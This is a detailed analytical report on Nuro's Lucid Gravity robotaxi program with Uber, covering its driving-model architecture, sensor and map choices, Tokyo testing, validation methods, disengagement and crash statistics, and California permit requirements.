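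### A police officer waving traffic through a red light

Schwarz's example of a police officer waving traffic through becomes harder if the traffic light is red. The cameras record the gesture, and the learned model interprets it and plans a slow path across the junction. The readable output lists the officer as a person with a position and a track. A distance check can then confirm, without interpreting the gesture, that the car will pass at least, say, a metre and a half away.

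A check on traffic rules needs an exception for police directions. Without one, a rule against crossing on red would reject a plan to proceed, and the car would stay stopped in front of an officer who was telling it to move. To apply the exception, the software has to identify the person as an officer and detect that the signal is meant for this car. That information probably comes from the learned model, so the check would no longer be independent of the model's judgement. If the model misidentified a passer-by hailing a friend as an officer, it could send the car through a red light, and the check would allow it.

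Nuro could instead keep the rule strict and have the car request help from a remote assistant. That would be safer if the model were wrong, but the car would block the junction while it waited. Schwarz said that readable outputs let Nuro enforce safety constraints, but did not say how the system resolves a conflict between those constraints and the model's interpretation of a gesture. A sensible design would make the limits on distance nearly absolute and allow exceptions to traffic rules only on strong evidence.

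### The parallel autonomy stack

Nuro lists "a backup parallel autonomy stack" separately from its checks on the AI system. A check can reject a driving plan, but if the main computer fails, there may be no plan to check, and a second driving system can still stop the car.

In its Texas plan, Nuro says its vehicles are designed to continue safely after a single fault, and that after a "significant" fault they turn on their hazard lights and come to a safe stop. Nuro does not define "significant", so we don't know whether the backup could finish a trip or would only pull over. According to the plan, the Gravity also has two low-voltage batteries. If one failed, the other could keep a backup computer running, provided the wiring kept the two supplies separate.

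A backup helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the main system. Suppose each system misses one hazard in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same hazard once in 100 million. But if one in a hundred of the main system's failures had a cause that also made the backup fail, such as mud on a shared camera, both would fail about once in a million. Separate sensors, software and training data reduce this overlap. It is unclear from Nuro's description how much the two systems share.

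Under the same plan, the car waits after a weather-related stop until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. Nuro also says a remote specialist "may be able to maneuver the vehicle via teleoperation" if emergency workers ask. That would be remote driving under SAE's definitions, an exception Ferguson did not mention when describing remote assistance.

### The Universal Autonomy Model

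Nuro introduced its Universal Autonomy Model on 21 April 2026. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Nuro News & Updates* calls it a hybrid end-to-end foundation model, trained on nine years of data, with structured outputs for safety and for adapting to new places. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data so that it can serve several purposes. The "structured outputs" are probably the objects, classes and tracks that Schwarz described.

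The robotaxi very likely uses this model or a close relative, since the companies had already said in January that it uses an "end-to-end AI foundation model". Nuro's safety page, however, describes a foundation model for perception and separate "AI-first behavior" software. The two descriptions are compatible if the parts are distinct but Nuro trains them together. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo argued that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and does not rule out separate modules.

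Nuro has collected data for nine years, but its dataset is not necessarily large. In 2025, Nuro counted more than 1.4 million autonomous miles in the United States. Waymo had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, over 140 times as many. Nuro also has recordings of people driving, including from a tour of 59 US cities in 2024. Those recordings are useful for imitation learning, subject to the limits that Booher and colleagues identified.

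### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

For nearly two decades, developers agreed that a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla departed from that view in 2016, choosing to rely on cameras and computing power. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that lidar and radar cost too much, are harder to scale and are not necessary for safety, according to a summary by Contrary Research.

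The argument about scale has some merit, because a company that fits only cameras can afford to put them in every car it sells and use those cars to collect training data. In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, Koopman contrasts Tesla's large data-gathering fleet with the smaller fleets of companies that use lidar, but warns that the choice of sensor is probably not the most important difference between them.

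Sensor cost matters less for a robotaxi than for a private car. If extra sensors added $5,000 to a car that drove 250,000 miles in service, they would cost 2 cents a mile. A private buyer would pay the whole $5,000 upfront and drive far fewer miles each year.

Nuro's co-chief executive joined the dispute in March 2026 with *The Sensor Debate* (Zhu, 2026), which discusses vision, lidar and "the path to real autonomy". Schwarz later cautiously defended using cameras, lidar and radar together, telling Dickmann that a camera-only system might drive better than an average person without being the best design for a car with no driver. Nuro therefore keeps all three sensors unless it can show that one of them adds nothing to safety in a particular operational design domain.

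This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove a sensor, which is reasonable because failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal. But Schwarz did not rule out change. Lidar is getting cheaper while radar is getting sharper, and he called the race between them "open". Nuro would look at which individual units it could move or remove before giving up lidar or radar completely. It would also learn from a larger fleet which sensors contribute most in dangerous situations.

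Waymo has more experience to draw on. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility in its tests was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed. The article gives no figures and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start. Tesla already offers driverless paid rides, so cameras alone can evidently support some Level 4 driving. It is still disputed whether they can do so as safely, in equally difficult conditions and at a similar scale.

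### How much to rely on a map

It is less clear whether robotaxis need high-definition maps. Wayve, a British company, doesn't use them and argues that this lets it enter new cities with little local work, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo*. Driving without these maps also avoids errors caused by outdated ones.

Waymo still uses maps. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, a kind of memory that helps when visibility is poor. With the map, the car can devote more of its computing to anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

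In *The Map Debate*, Zhu (2026) asked whether self-driving cars need such maps at all. Nuro's approach lies between Wayve's and Waymo's. It combines live perception with "low-cost map priors", which are map data that the system treats as a starting point and not as the truth. The aerial photographs in Nuro's localization research are one example. Nuro says the same geospatial model helps locate the car, detect road features and calibrate the sensors while the car is driving.

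The compromise works only if the network relies on the sensors over the map when the map is wrong. Bateman and colleagues reported that Nuro's experimental 2024 mapping network often failed to do this at rebuilt junctions. Nuro now says its system responds to changing roads in real time, but its product page includes no test results showing that it has fixed this problem.

### The case for a single network

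Some developers call purely end-to-end driving "AV 2.0" to distinguish it from older systems made of many separate modules. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies pursuing it. Zhu called AV 2.0 a myth in *The Architecture Debate* (2026).

In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, qwagrox quotes two main reasons that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has given for using a single network. First, human values are hard to write as rules and easier to learn from data. For example, a driver may cross a lane line slightly to give a cyclist more room, and a rule for this would have to weigh the cyclist's comfort against the oncoming traffic, the width of the road and many other things. Second, the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined.

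Wayve adds that a single network can adapt more easily to new cities. Supporters of Wayve and Tesla also cite the "bitter lesson", an observation from AI research that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to overtake systems built on human expertise.

These are good arguments against writing a whole planner by hand, but they are weaker against Nuro's hybrid, in which the network learns how much room to give the cyclist and the rules only exclude plans that come too close. The network can also pass on more information than an engineer's list of objects contains. But engineers still face the problem of writing down human judgement whenever a rule needs exceptions, such as when a police officer overrides a red light.

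Nuro's main objection to a single network is that engineers cannot test it properly. Xinzhou Wu of Nvidia made a similar argument in an interview published by TechYes and said Nvidia pairs an end-to-end model with a conventional system that is easier to verify. Thirumalai went further and told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo has tried such systems, which gives the statement some weight, but it has not published a comparison that Tesla or Wayve could examine.

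The two sides' systems may also be more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network, but could not find out how it works. A company that sells cars or raises money by promising a radically new method has a reason to play down such additions, and Waymo has a reason to emphasise its safeguards.

### Waymo's published design

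Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's software in more detail than Nuro's staff described theirs in their interviews. In Waymo's system, a fast network uses camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and build a richer internal description of the scene. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text, helps with unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, the model can prompt the car to turn round. A third network combines both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which separate software then checks.

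| | Nuro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, solid-state lidar, radar | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Map | Live perception with low-cost map data | Detailed map, continuously updated |
| Learned model | Hybrid end-to-end foundation model | Three networks trained together |
| Readable outputs | Objects, classes, tracks | Objects, their attributes, road layout |
| Check on the plan | Distance and traffic rules | Physical limits and traffic laws |

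Waymo uses the vision-language model to interpret a police officer's hand signals. The model is too slow to control the car and estimates positions poorly, so it only supplies hints to the faster software. Nuro also uses machine learning to interpret such gestures, but Schwarz did not say whether this involves a language model. LAMBDA, Nuro's earlier language model, only produced commentary on the driving.

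Nuro's and Waymo's checks may differ more than the table suggests. Nuro calls its checks "traditional". Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop" but also "AI-based", and says it uses reinforcement learning. A learned check may handle exceptions better than a conventional one, but it is harder to verify. It can also make mistakes, so Waymo still has part of the problem it sees in purely end-to-end systems.

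### Tokyo without Japanese training data

On 11 March 2026, Nuro announced in *One Model, All Roads* (2026) that it was testing autonomous driving in Tokyo, its first such testing abroad. Sriram (2026) reported in *Nuro's Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment* that the company said it had not trained the system on Japanese driving data. Nuro calls this "zero-shot" autonomy, a machine learning term for doing a task without training examples of it.

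Traffic in Tokyo keeps to the left, many streets are narrow, and the signs and lane markings differ from American ones. Nuro first tested the system in simulation and on a closed course in Las Vegas. The company also used "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions but doesn't control the car, so engineers can compare its choices with a human driver's. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA- and Uber-backed Nuro is testing autonomous vehicles in Tokyo*, the public-road test involved a "handful" of cars with safety operators, whom Japanese law requires.

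However, Nuro had already been collecting data in Japan. Wessling (2025), in *Nuro brings autonomous vehicle test fleet to Japan for data collection*, reported in April 2025 that Nuro was sending a fleet there to improve its AI model. On a web page about the campaign, Nuro said it was continuously training the Nuro Driver on recordings from Japan combined with data from its driving in the United States.

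Both statements can be true if Nuro did not use the Japanese data to train the version it tested in Tokyo. It could have used those recordings only to measure the model's performance. But engineers who see a model's mistakes on Japanese roads can change its design or its American training data in response, so local data can influence a system without entering its training set. They can also mirror American recordings to imitate driving on the left. To assess the zero-shot claim, outsiders would need to know how Nuro used the data it had collected.

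The test shows that Nuro was confident enough to let the system control a car on unfamiliar streets with a person ready to take over. It would be good evidence that the system had learned general driving skills, and not just the habits of Californian traffic, if the system handled most junctions and lane changes without help. Neither Sriram nor Engadget gives the mileage, the routes or the number of times an operator intervened, so the published description could fit a car that needed help every kilometre or every thousand. TechRepublic's *Nuro Tests Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicles in Tokyo* reasonably called the test an early proof point and not a verdict.

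Wayve makes a similar claim, saying it drove in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan within a year without tuning its system for each one. Waymo has taken longer in Tokyo. According to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, it arrived in 2025 and its cars drove there for a year under the supervision of local taxi staff before it agreed with its partners to prepare a driverless service for 2027. Even if a system can drive in a city on the first day, a company still needs to validate it there before removing the operator.

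Nuro also had a commercial reason to choose Tokyo. Chapin told Bloomberg that several Japanese carmakers were "very interesting potential customers" (*US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets*, 2026), and Toyota is already an investor. A carmaker that sells in dozens of countries would save a great deal if one driving model could work in all of them with little local training. But Nuro plans to add Japanese data to its model over time, so it evidently expects that data to improve the driving.

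## Testing with a safety operator and what it shows, December 2025 to November 2026

Nuro's main test of the robotaxi ran for almost a year in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston, with a fleet that grew to more than 100 Gravitys and a safety operator in every car. The companies have published little about how well those cars drove. Most of the figures that outsiders can check come from regulators and largely concern Nuro's other vehicles.

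### The test fleet and the employee rides

The first test cars arrived in September 2025, and people drove them for the first few months, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). The cars began driving themselves in the Bay Area in December, according to the companies' CES announcement, which Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*. In *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, Faisal (2026) writes that Nuro tested around the clock in both the Bay Area and Houston from December, while Kothari gives January as the start. Chowdhry mentions only the Bay Area, so testing in Houston may have started a little later.

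In April 2026, selected Uber employees began ordering rides in the cars through the Uber app. Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* quotes Nuro as saying that the rides would test the driving system, the car and the passenger's experience together. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* says the rides also tested picking up and dropping off passengers. Nuro had gained little practice at this from its delivery pods.

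Crash data don't capture everything that can go wrong on a taxi ride. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish "road safety" from "community safety", which concerns the people inside the car and those it passes at the kerb. A robotaxi that drops a passenger on the wrong side of a busy road at night puts that passenger in danger even if it never crashes.

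Employee rides can reveal such problems, but they are an easier test than rides with the public. Uber's staff know they are in a prototype and can ask the trained operator in the front seat for help. They are also less likely than the public to be drunk, lost or travelling with small children. Neither Electrek nor The Next Web reports how many rides the employees took or how often the operator had to step in.

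### How Nuro divides up the testing

Schwarz told Dickmann that Nuro first divides the operational design domain (ODD) into kinds of situation, such as turning, merging, yielding and meeting an emergency vehicle. It then writes requirements for each, based on how the car ought to behave and on local traffic law, and collects evidence that the system meets them. This is more structured than driving for a year and counting problems, which would be a poor way to validate a robotaxi because the most dangerous situations are rare.

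That evidence can come from public roads, a closed course or simulation. The thing under test also varies, from the complete car to a virtual one or a single subsystem. Nuro matches the test to the question:

| What Nuro wants to test | Main source of evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine lane changes | Recorded road miles | Plenty of examples |
| Near-crashes | Reconstructed scenes and simulation | Too rare and dangerous to collect by driving |
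| Sensor dropouts and timing errors | Simulation | Engineers can try thousands of variations |
| The car's response to a real broken part | Closed course | Real hardware, with no bystanders |
| Detecting a given object in rain | Test of the perception software alone | Isolates one ability |

The third and fourth rows are examples of fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose. If a car had 20 sensors and Nuro wanted to test the failure of each one in 500 kinds of situation, it would need 10,000 tests, not counting cases where two sensors fail together, so most of this work has to happen in simulation. Tests on the closed course then show whether a real car responds as the simulated one did. Faisal reports that Nuro ran the Gravity without an operator on its closed course in Las Vegas before doing so on public roads, and that the closed-course tests included encounters with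 pedestrians and violations of right of way.

Nuro also reruns old tests on new software, which is called regression testing. This is essential for a learned model because retraining it to handle roadworks better can make it slightly worse at merging, and nobody can see that change by reading the code.

Modules that work well separately may not drive well together, so Nuro also measures the complete system with its own metrics. It says a vehicle must pass "dozens of validation categories" before it drives without an operator. Nuro's safety page lists a sensible series of steps from setting goals to deployment, but outsiders cannot tell how hard the process is to pass because the page omits the metrics and the scores a car needs.

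### Scenario coverage

Road tests could disprove one of Schwarz's claims, that cars on the road should meet only new instances of situations Nuro has already listed, and no new categories, because the list should be complete. Scenario coverage, the subject of a March 2026 post by Nuro's engineers (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026), in *Scenario Coverage*), is used to check this. For De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, the central question is whether the scenarios a developer has collected cover all relevant aspects of the system's ODD.

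A simple measure is

coverage = categories with at least n test scenarios ÷ all categories in the ODD

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten manoeuvres, six kinds of road user, four road layouts, three levels of light and three kinds of weather already give 10 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations, many of which hardly ever occur. If a situation arises once in 100,000 miles, 100 cars that each drive 50 miles a day will meet it about every 20 days and take more than a year and a half to collect 30 examples.

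Nuro fills some of these gaps with artificial scenes. Bonny and colleagues show one that Nuro generated from a plain-language description. An engineer who lacked examples of a cyclist emerging from behind a stopped bus at dusk could describe that scene instead of waiting for it to happen. In *SeniorStaff Systems Engineer*, a job advertisement for the coverage programme, Nuro asks for experience with generative AI and with methods that rebuild 3D scenes from images.

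Measuring coverage does not reveal a category that nobody thought of. Statistics can give some warning, however. If engineers label N situations from road tests and find n₁ categories that appear exactly once, the chance that the next situation belongs to a category they have not yet met is roughly

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

With 50,000 labelled situations and 10 categories seen once, the estimated chance that the next situation belongs to a new category is 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the fleet of 100 cars would meet a new category every day if it recorded one situation a mile. Nuro's job advertisement lists Bayesian statistics, which suits this kind of estimate, as a preferred skill, but the company has not published its own figure for new categories. Even if the tests covered every category, the car would still have to pass them.

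### Simulated "what-ifs"

Nuro wrote about simulated "what-ifs" in June 2025. Engineers turn one recording of a real event into hundreds of tests by changing details and running it again. For the pedestrian who steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, they could move the pedestrian to 15 metres, make the road wet, or add a van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment.

The method is especially useful after a safety operator takes over. The recording shows that the operator braked, but not whether the car would have braked on its own half a second later. In simulation, engineers can remove the operator's input and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car stops in time, the operator was being cautious. If it hits a pedestrian, the takeover prevented a crash, and Nuro has a serious fault to fix.

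The answer is reliable only if the simulator models both other road users and the physics accurately. Other road users have to react believably to the car's changed behaviour, which they could not do in the CIMRL tests because they repeated their recorded movements. As an example of the physics, a car travelling at 45 mph that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 51 metres. If worn tyres or a damp road reduced that braking rate to 3.6, it would need 56 metres, and a simulator that missed the difference would count some collisions as safe stops. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether AI-generated simulations reflect reality well enough. Schwarz said that simulation could not be the whole argument for safety.

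Waymo has published more about its equivalent tests, including the standard its software has to meet. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes simulations in which another road user creates a sudden danger. Waymo compares its system's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. In the pedestrian example, such a driver might travel 11 metres during a one-second reaction and another 8 metres while braking as hard as the tyres allow, stopping about a metre short of the pedestrian. A system that hit the pedestrian would therefore do worse than the human model.

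That is a demanding standard, because many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone. But the tests cover only dangers that other people create, and Waymo ran all of them in simulation, so they share the weakness that Axios reported. Kusano says the set of scenarios has become representative after more than ten years of road testing. Nuro's claim that its list is complete would be easier to believe with similar evidence.

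### What the disengagement reports show

A disengagement is a moment when the safety operator takes control because the technology has failed or for some other concern. California requires companies with testing permits to report them each year. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* compares the figures that Nuro and two competitors filed with the state's DMV:

| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
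|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

These numbers look bad for Nuro, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that was fighting a ballot measure from Uber on injury lawsuits, presented them that way. Its headline says that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. But 646 miles is an average. If takeovers happened at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none:

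e^(−700/646) ≈ 0.34

A bigger problem is that the figures almost certainly include no autonomous driving by the robotaxi, because the DMV's 2025 reporting year ended on 30 November 2025 and the Gravity began driving itself in December. The 244 disengagements therefore came from other vehicles, running Nuro's software as it was just before the programme started.

Chance alone can't explain the fall from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it had 244. The software may have got worse, perhaps for a time while Nuro introduced new models. Nuro may also have moved to harder roads or told its operators to step in sooner. The mileage and disengagement counts aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

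Comparisons between companies are even weaker. The Robot Report points out that each company decides what counts as a disengagement, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the result a "messy statistic" for the same reason. The table, taken literally, would imply that Zoox's system is three times as reliable as Waymo's. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also leave out simulation, private roads, tests in other states and anything a company does under a deployment permit, so they don't cover most of Waymo's passenger service or any of Nuro's driving in Houston.

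The gap between Nuro and Waymo is a factor of 30, which is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. Waymo was already reporting 11,000 miles per disengagement in early 2019, according to Robohub. The figures are reasonable evidence that Nuro's system needed much more supervision than Waymo's in 2025, but they can't show how much more, or whether the Gravity has closed the gap.

The next annual report would cover December 2025 to November 2026, almost exactly the period of the supervised tests. If the DMV published it in February again, it would appear in the quarter when Uber plans to open the service. However, the DMV said in February 2026 that it expected to finalise new rules that year. The new rules would replace disengagements with more specific events, including traffic violations, system failures and driverless cars that get stuck.

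Under the new measures, companies would also report hard braking, defined as braking above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. Unlike a disengagement count, this measure does not depend on how nervous an operator is or how a company defines the event. But it would apply only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it would leave out the slower streets where people are most likely to step off a kerb. A car may also brake hard because another driver made a mistake, and a car that fails to notice a pedestrian may not brake at all.

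### What a crash report shows

Companies have less room to decide what counts as a crash. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also requires reports of many crashes in which the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

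Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Nuro's report of a crash in Houston in January 2026. The test vehicle, a Toyota Prius, had stopped autonomously at a stop sign, facing a four-lane one-way street blocked by slow traffic. The operator switched off the self-driving system and drove through a gap between the queuing cars, and one of them hit the Prius from the left. The Prius was moving at 4 mph, and nobody was hurt.

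Under NHTSA's rule, the crash is reportable even though a person was driving. A tally of crashes during autonomous driving would exclude it, which is fair because the software did not choose the gap. With nobody at the wheel, the car would have had to wait, get help from a remote assistant or find a gap by itself. The report can't show which it would have done, or how well, because the software did not have to handle the situation.

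The report also shows that Nuro was still testing Priuses in Houston after the Gravity programme began. Nuro withheld, as confidential business information, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), so outsiders can't tell whether the system should have been able to handle the junction. Platform Aeronaut notes that involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

Reports like this can show what kinds of crashes occur. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which NHTSA does not collect with the reports. The DMV's mileage data could supply that number for California, but not for Houston.

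### Two million miles without an at-fault incident

Nuro has its own summary of its record: more than two million autonomous miles "with zero at-fault incidents". Suppose the claim is exactly right. If such incidents happen at random at a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of seeing none in m million miles is

P(0) = e^(−λm)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For m = 2, this gives

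e^(−2λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / 2 ≈ 1.5

With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1.5 at-fault incidents per million miles. It might be far lower, but two million miles is too small a sample to tell.

US police record roughly six million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. If one driver is to blame for each crash, the average driver causes about 1.9 recorded crashes per million miles. Nuro's upper limit is a little lower, so on a generous reading the company has shown that its vehicles cause fewer crashes per mile than the average American driver.

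The reading is generous mainly because a safety operator was ready to take over for most of the two million miles, so the clean record reflects both the operators and the software. In 2025, Nuro's operators in California took over about 1,550 times per million miles. If just 1% of those takeovers prevented an at-fault crash, the software alone would have caused about 15 crashes per million miles, eight times the human rate. For the software's rate to stay below 1.5 per million miles, no more than about one takeover in 1,000 could have prevented such a crash. Nuro could estimate the true share with its what-if simulations, but it has not published an estimate.

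The total also covers very different kinds of driving. It presumably includes delivery pods limited to 25 mph, Priuses that Nuro was testing at 65 mph in 2024, and the Gravity, all on software that changed many times. A pod's clean record at 25 mph is weak evidence that a large SUV is safe at 45 mph.

Nuro does not say how many of the miles the robotaxi drove. The company had counted more than 1.4 million in 2025, so perhaps 600,000 came later. Even if the Gravity drove all of those, its upper limit would be 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 at-fault incidents per million miles, well above the human average. The total may be out of date, since 100 cars driving 50 miles a day would cover 1.8 million miles in a year. More miles would lower the limit, but Kothari reports that the cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those in the supervised phase, so some of the miles would still come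 from an older version.

"At-fault" is much narrower than "crash", and Nuro does not define it or explain who decides. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, the police would usually blame the driver behind. Nuro could record any number of these crashes, including ones that injure passengers, and still claim zero at-fault incidents. A count of all crashes, whoever caused them, would include these.

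### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

This table uses the same calculation to show how much driving each kind of comparison needs. The human rates are approximate national figures. The last column gives the distance a system would have to drive without such an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than the human rate.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed with no event |
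|---|---|---|
| Crash recorded by police | 1.9 per million miles | 1.6 million |
| Crash with an injury | 0.5 per million miles | 6 million |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |

Average human drivers would cause about one injury crash in two million miles, with a 37% chance of causing none. Nuro's record therefore provides very little evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50 miles a day, would take 137 years to cover 250 million miles.

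No large fleet can expect to avoid every death, and allowing for some makes the task harder. Suppose a system really is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.96 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.2. Its developer would need to observe enough deaths for the random variation in their number to be small compared with that difference. The variation in a count of n is about √n, which gives the condition

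1.645 / √n ≤ (1.2 − 0.96) / 0.96 = 0.25

where 1.645 is the factor for 95% confidence. The result is n ≈ 43 deaths, which at 0.96 per 100 million miles takes about 4.5 billion miles. The research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion in a report that Consumer Watchdog quotes, which says developers would need hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions.

Consumer Watchdog uses the quotation to argue that Nuro has done too little testing. But no company could drive that far with safety operators before opening a service, so by that argument no robotaxi service, including Waymo's, could have opened. The quotation does show that nobody can establish a robotaxi's fatality rate before launch. A company has to rely on data from more frequent events, such as minor crashes and hard braking, and on simulations of severe crashes, then track the actual fatality rate as the fleet grows.

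### What Waymo publishes

Waymo can make a stronger case because its cars have driven 200 million miles without a human driver. Yarin and Anand write that Waymo claims over 90% fewer collisions than human drivers, and *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports its claim for serious crashes. At the human rate in the table, 200 million miles would produce about 100 injury crashes. If a robotaxi fleet had 10 over that distance, its expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18, and even 18 would be far fewer than 100.

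Those miles also avoid the main weakness of Nuro's miles, because no operator was in the car to prevent a crash. However, the research is Waymo's own (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*), and the result depends on which human drivers and roads Waymo uses for comparison. Even this record is too short to show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, who would cause only two or three deaths in 200 million miles.

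Nuro can't match that mileage soon, but it could publish its record in a form that outsiders can check. Ferguson has promised to release driving statistics. To improve on the two-million-mile claim, those statistics would have to list the Gravity's miles separately, divided into miles with and without an operator, and include every crash regardless of fault. For the supervised miles, the most informative number would be how many takeovers prevented a collision.

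## Permits, the first driverless tests and the delayed launch, May to December 2026

Nuro needed California's permission to remove the safety operator from the Gravity, regardless of its test record. Two state agencies share that decision, and a robotaxi company needs approval from both before it can charge for rides.

### California's two permit systems

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the vehicle, with separate permits for testing with a safety operator, driverless testing, and "deployment" (use beyond testing). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, licenses the passenger service. Its "pilot" permits, created in 2018, let a company carry passengers for free, and its "deployment" permits, added in 2020, let it charge fares. Each kind has a "drivered" version, with a safety operator in the car, and a driverless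 one. A company needs the corresponding DMV permit before it can get one from the CPUC.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Gravity robotaxi, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | DMV | Supervised tests | Nuro has it |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with no operator | Nuro has it |
| Drivered Pilot | CPUC | Free rides with an operator | Nuro has it |
| Driverless Pilot | CPUC | Free rides without an operator | No announcement |
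| Deployment | DMV | Commercial use of the vehicle | No announcement |
| Drivered Deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with an operator | No announcement |
| Driverless Deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without an operator | No announcement |

S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* gives the name of Nuro's CPUC permit. When Nuro announced the permit, EVMagz noted that the company still could not carry passengers without a safety driver or charge for trips. The deployment permit Nuro received in 2020 was for its R2 delivery pod and does not cover the robotaxi.

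The DMV relies mainly on documents and statements from the company. To test without an operator, a company has to certify that the car is Level 4 or 5, tell local authorities where it will drive, give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the car, and keep a communication link to a remote operator. To deploy the car, it also has to describe its testing and fit a recorder that saves data from the 30 seconds before a crash. A DMV permit is therefore much stronger evidence that Nuro has made these commitments than that its car drives well.

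Permits are also a poor way to rank companies. Faisal counts six companies allowed to test without a driver in California, including Waymo, Zoox and Nuro. Tesla already sells driverless rides elsewhere in the United States but had not applied for the California permit, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*.

In December 2016, Uber put its own self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a DMV permit, and the agency ordered them off the road about a week later (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). In 2018, another of its test cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator watched a television show on a phone. Uber later stopped developing its own system, and Nuro holds the testing permits for the current robotaxi.

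### The approvals still to come

Employee rides may not need all of the remaining permits. Uber's staff began riding with a safety operator in April 2026, apparently before Nuro had its CPUC permit, which suggests that the partners did not regard those trips as a public passenger service. Zoox set a precedent for driverless employee rides in 2023, when it began carrying its own staff in Foster City, south of San Francisco, under a DMV testing permit. However, Uber's staff do not work for Nuro, and EVMagz describes Nuro's DMV approval as covering cars with nobody in them, so the partners may need further permission for driverless rides.

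A company needs both a DMV deployment permit and the CPUC's Driverless Deployment permit to charge the public for driverless rides. In December 2022, Waymo applied to the CPUC for permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco, and it received permission in August 2023 despite objections from city officials. When Waymo asked in January 2024 to extend its service to Los Angeles and the Peninsula, the commission took about six weeks to decide. Nuro's case falls between the two because it would be a first application, which invites more scrutiny than an extension, but would cover suburbs where Waymo already operates. If the CPUC took eight months again, approval would come about four months after the planned launch, even if Nuro had applied on the day of the November announcement.

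The partners could offer free driverless rides with only the Driverless Pilot permit from the CPUC and the DMV permit Nuro already has. But the companies have promised a commercial launch, which Kothari describes as paid rides for the public.

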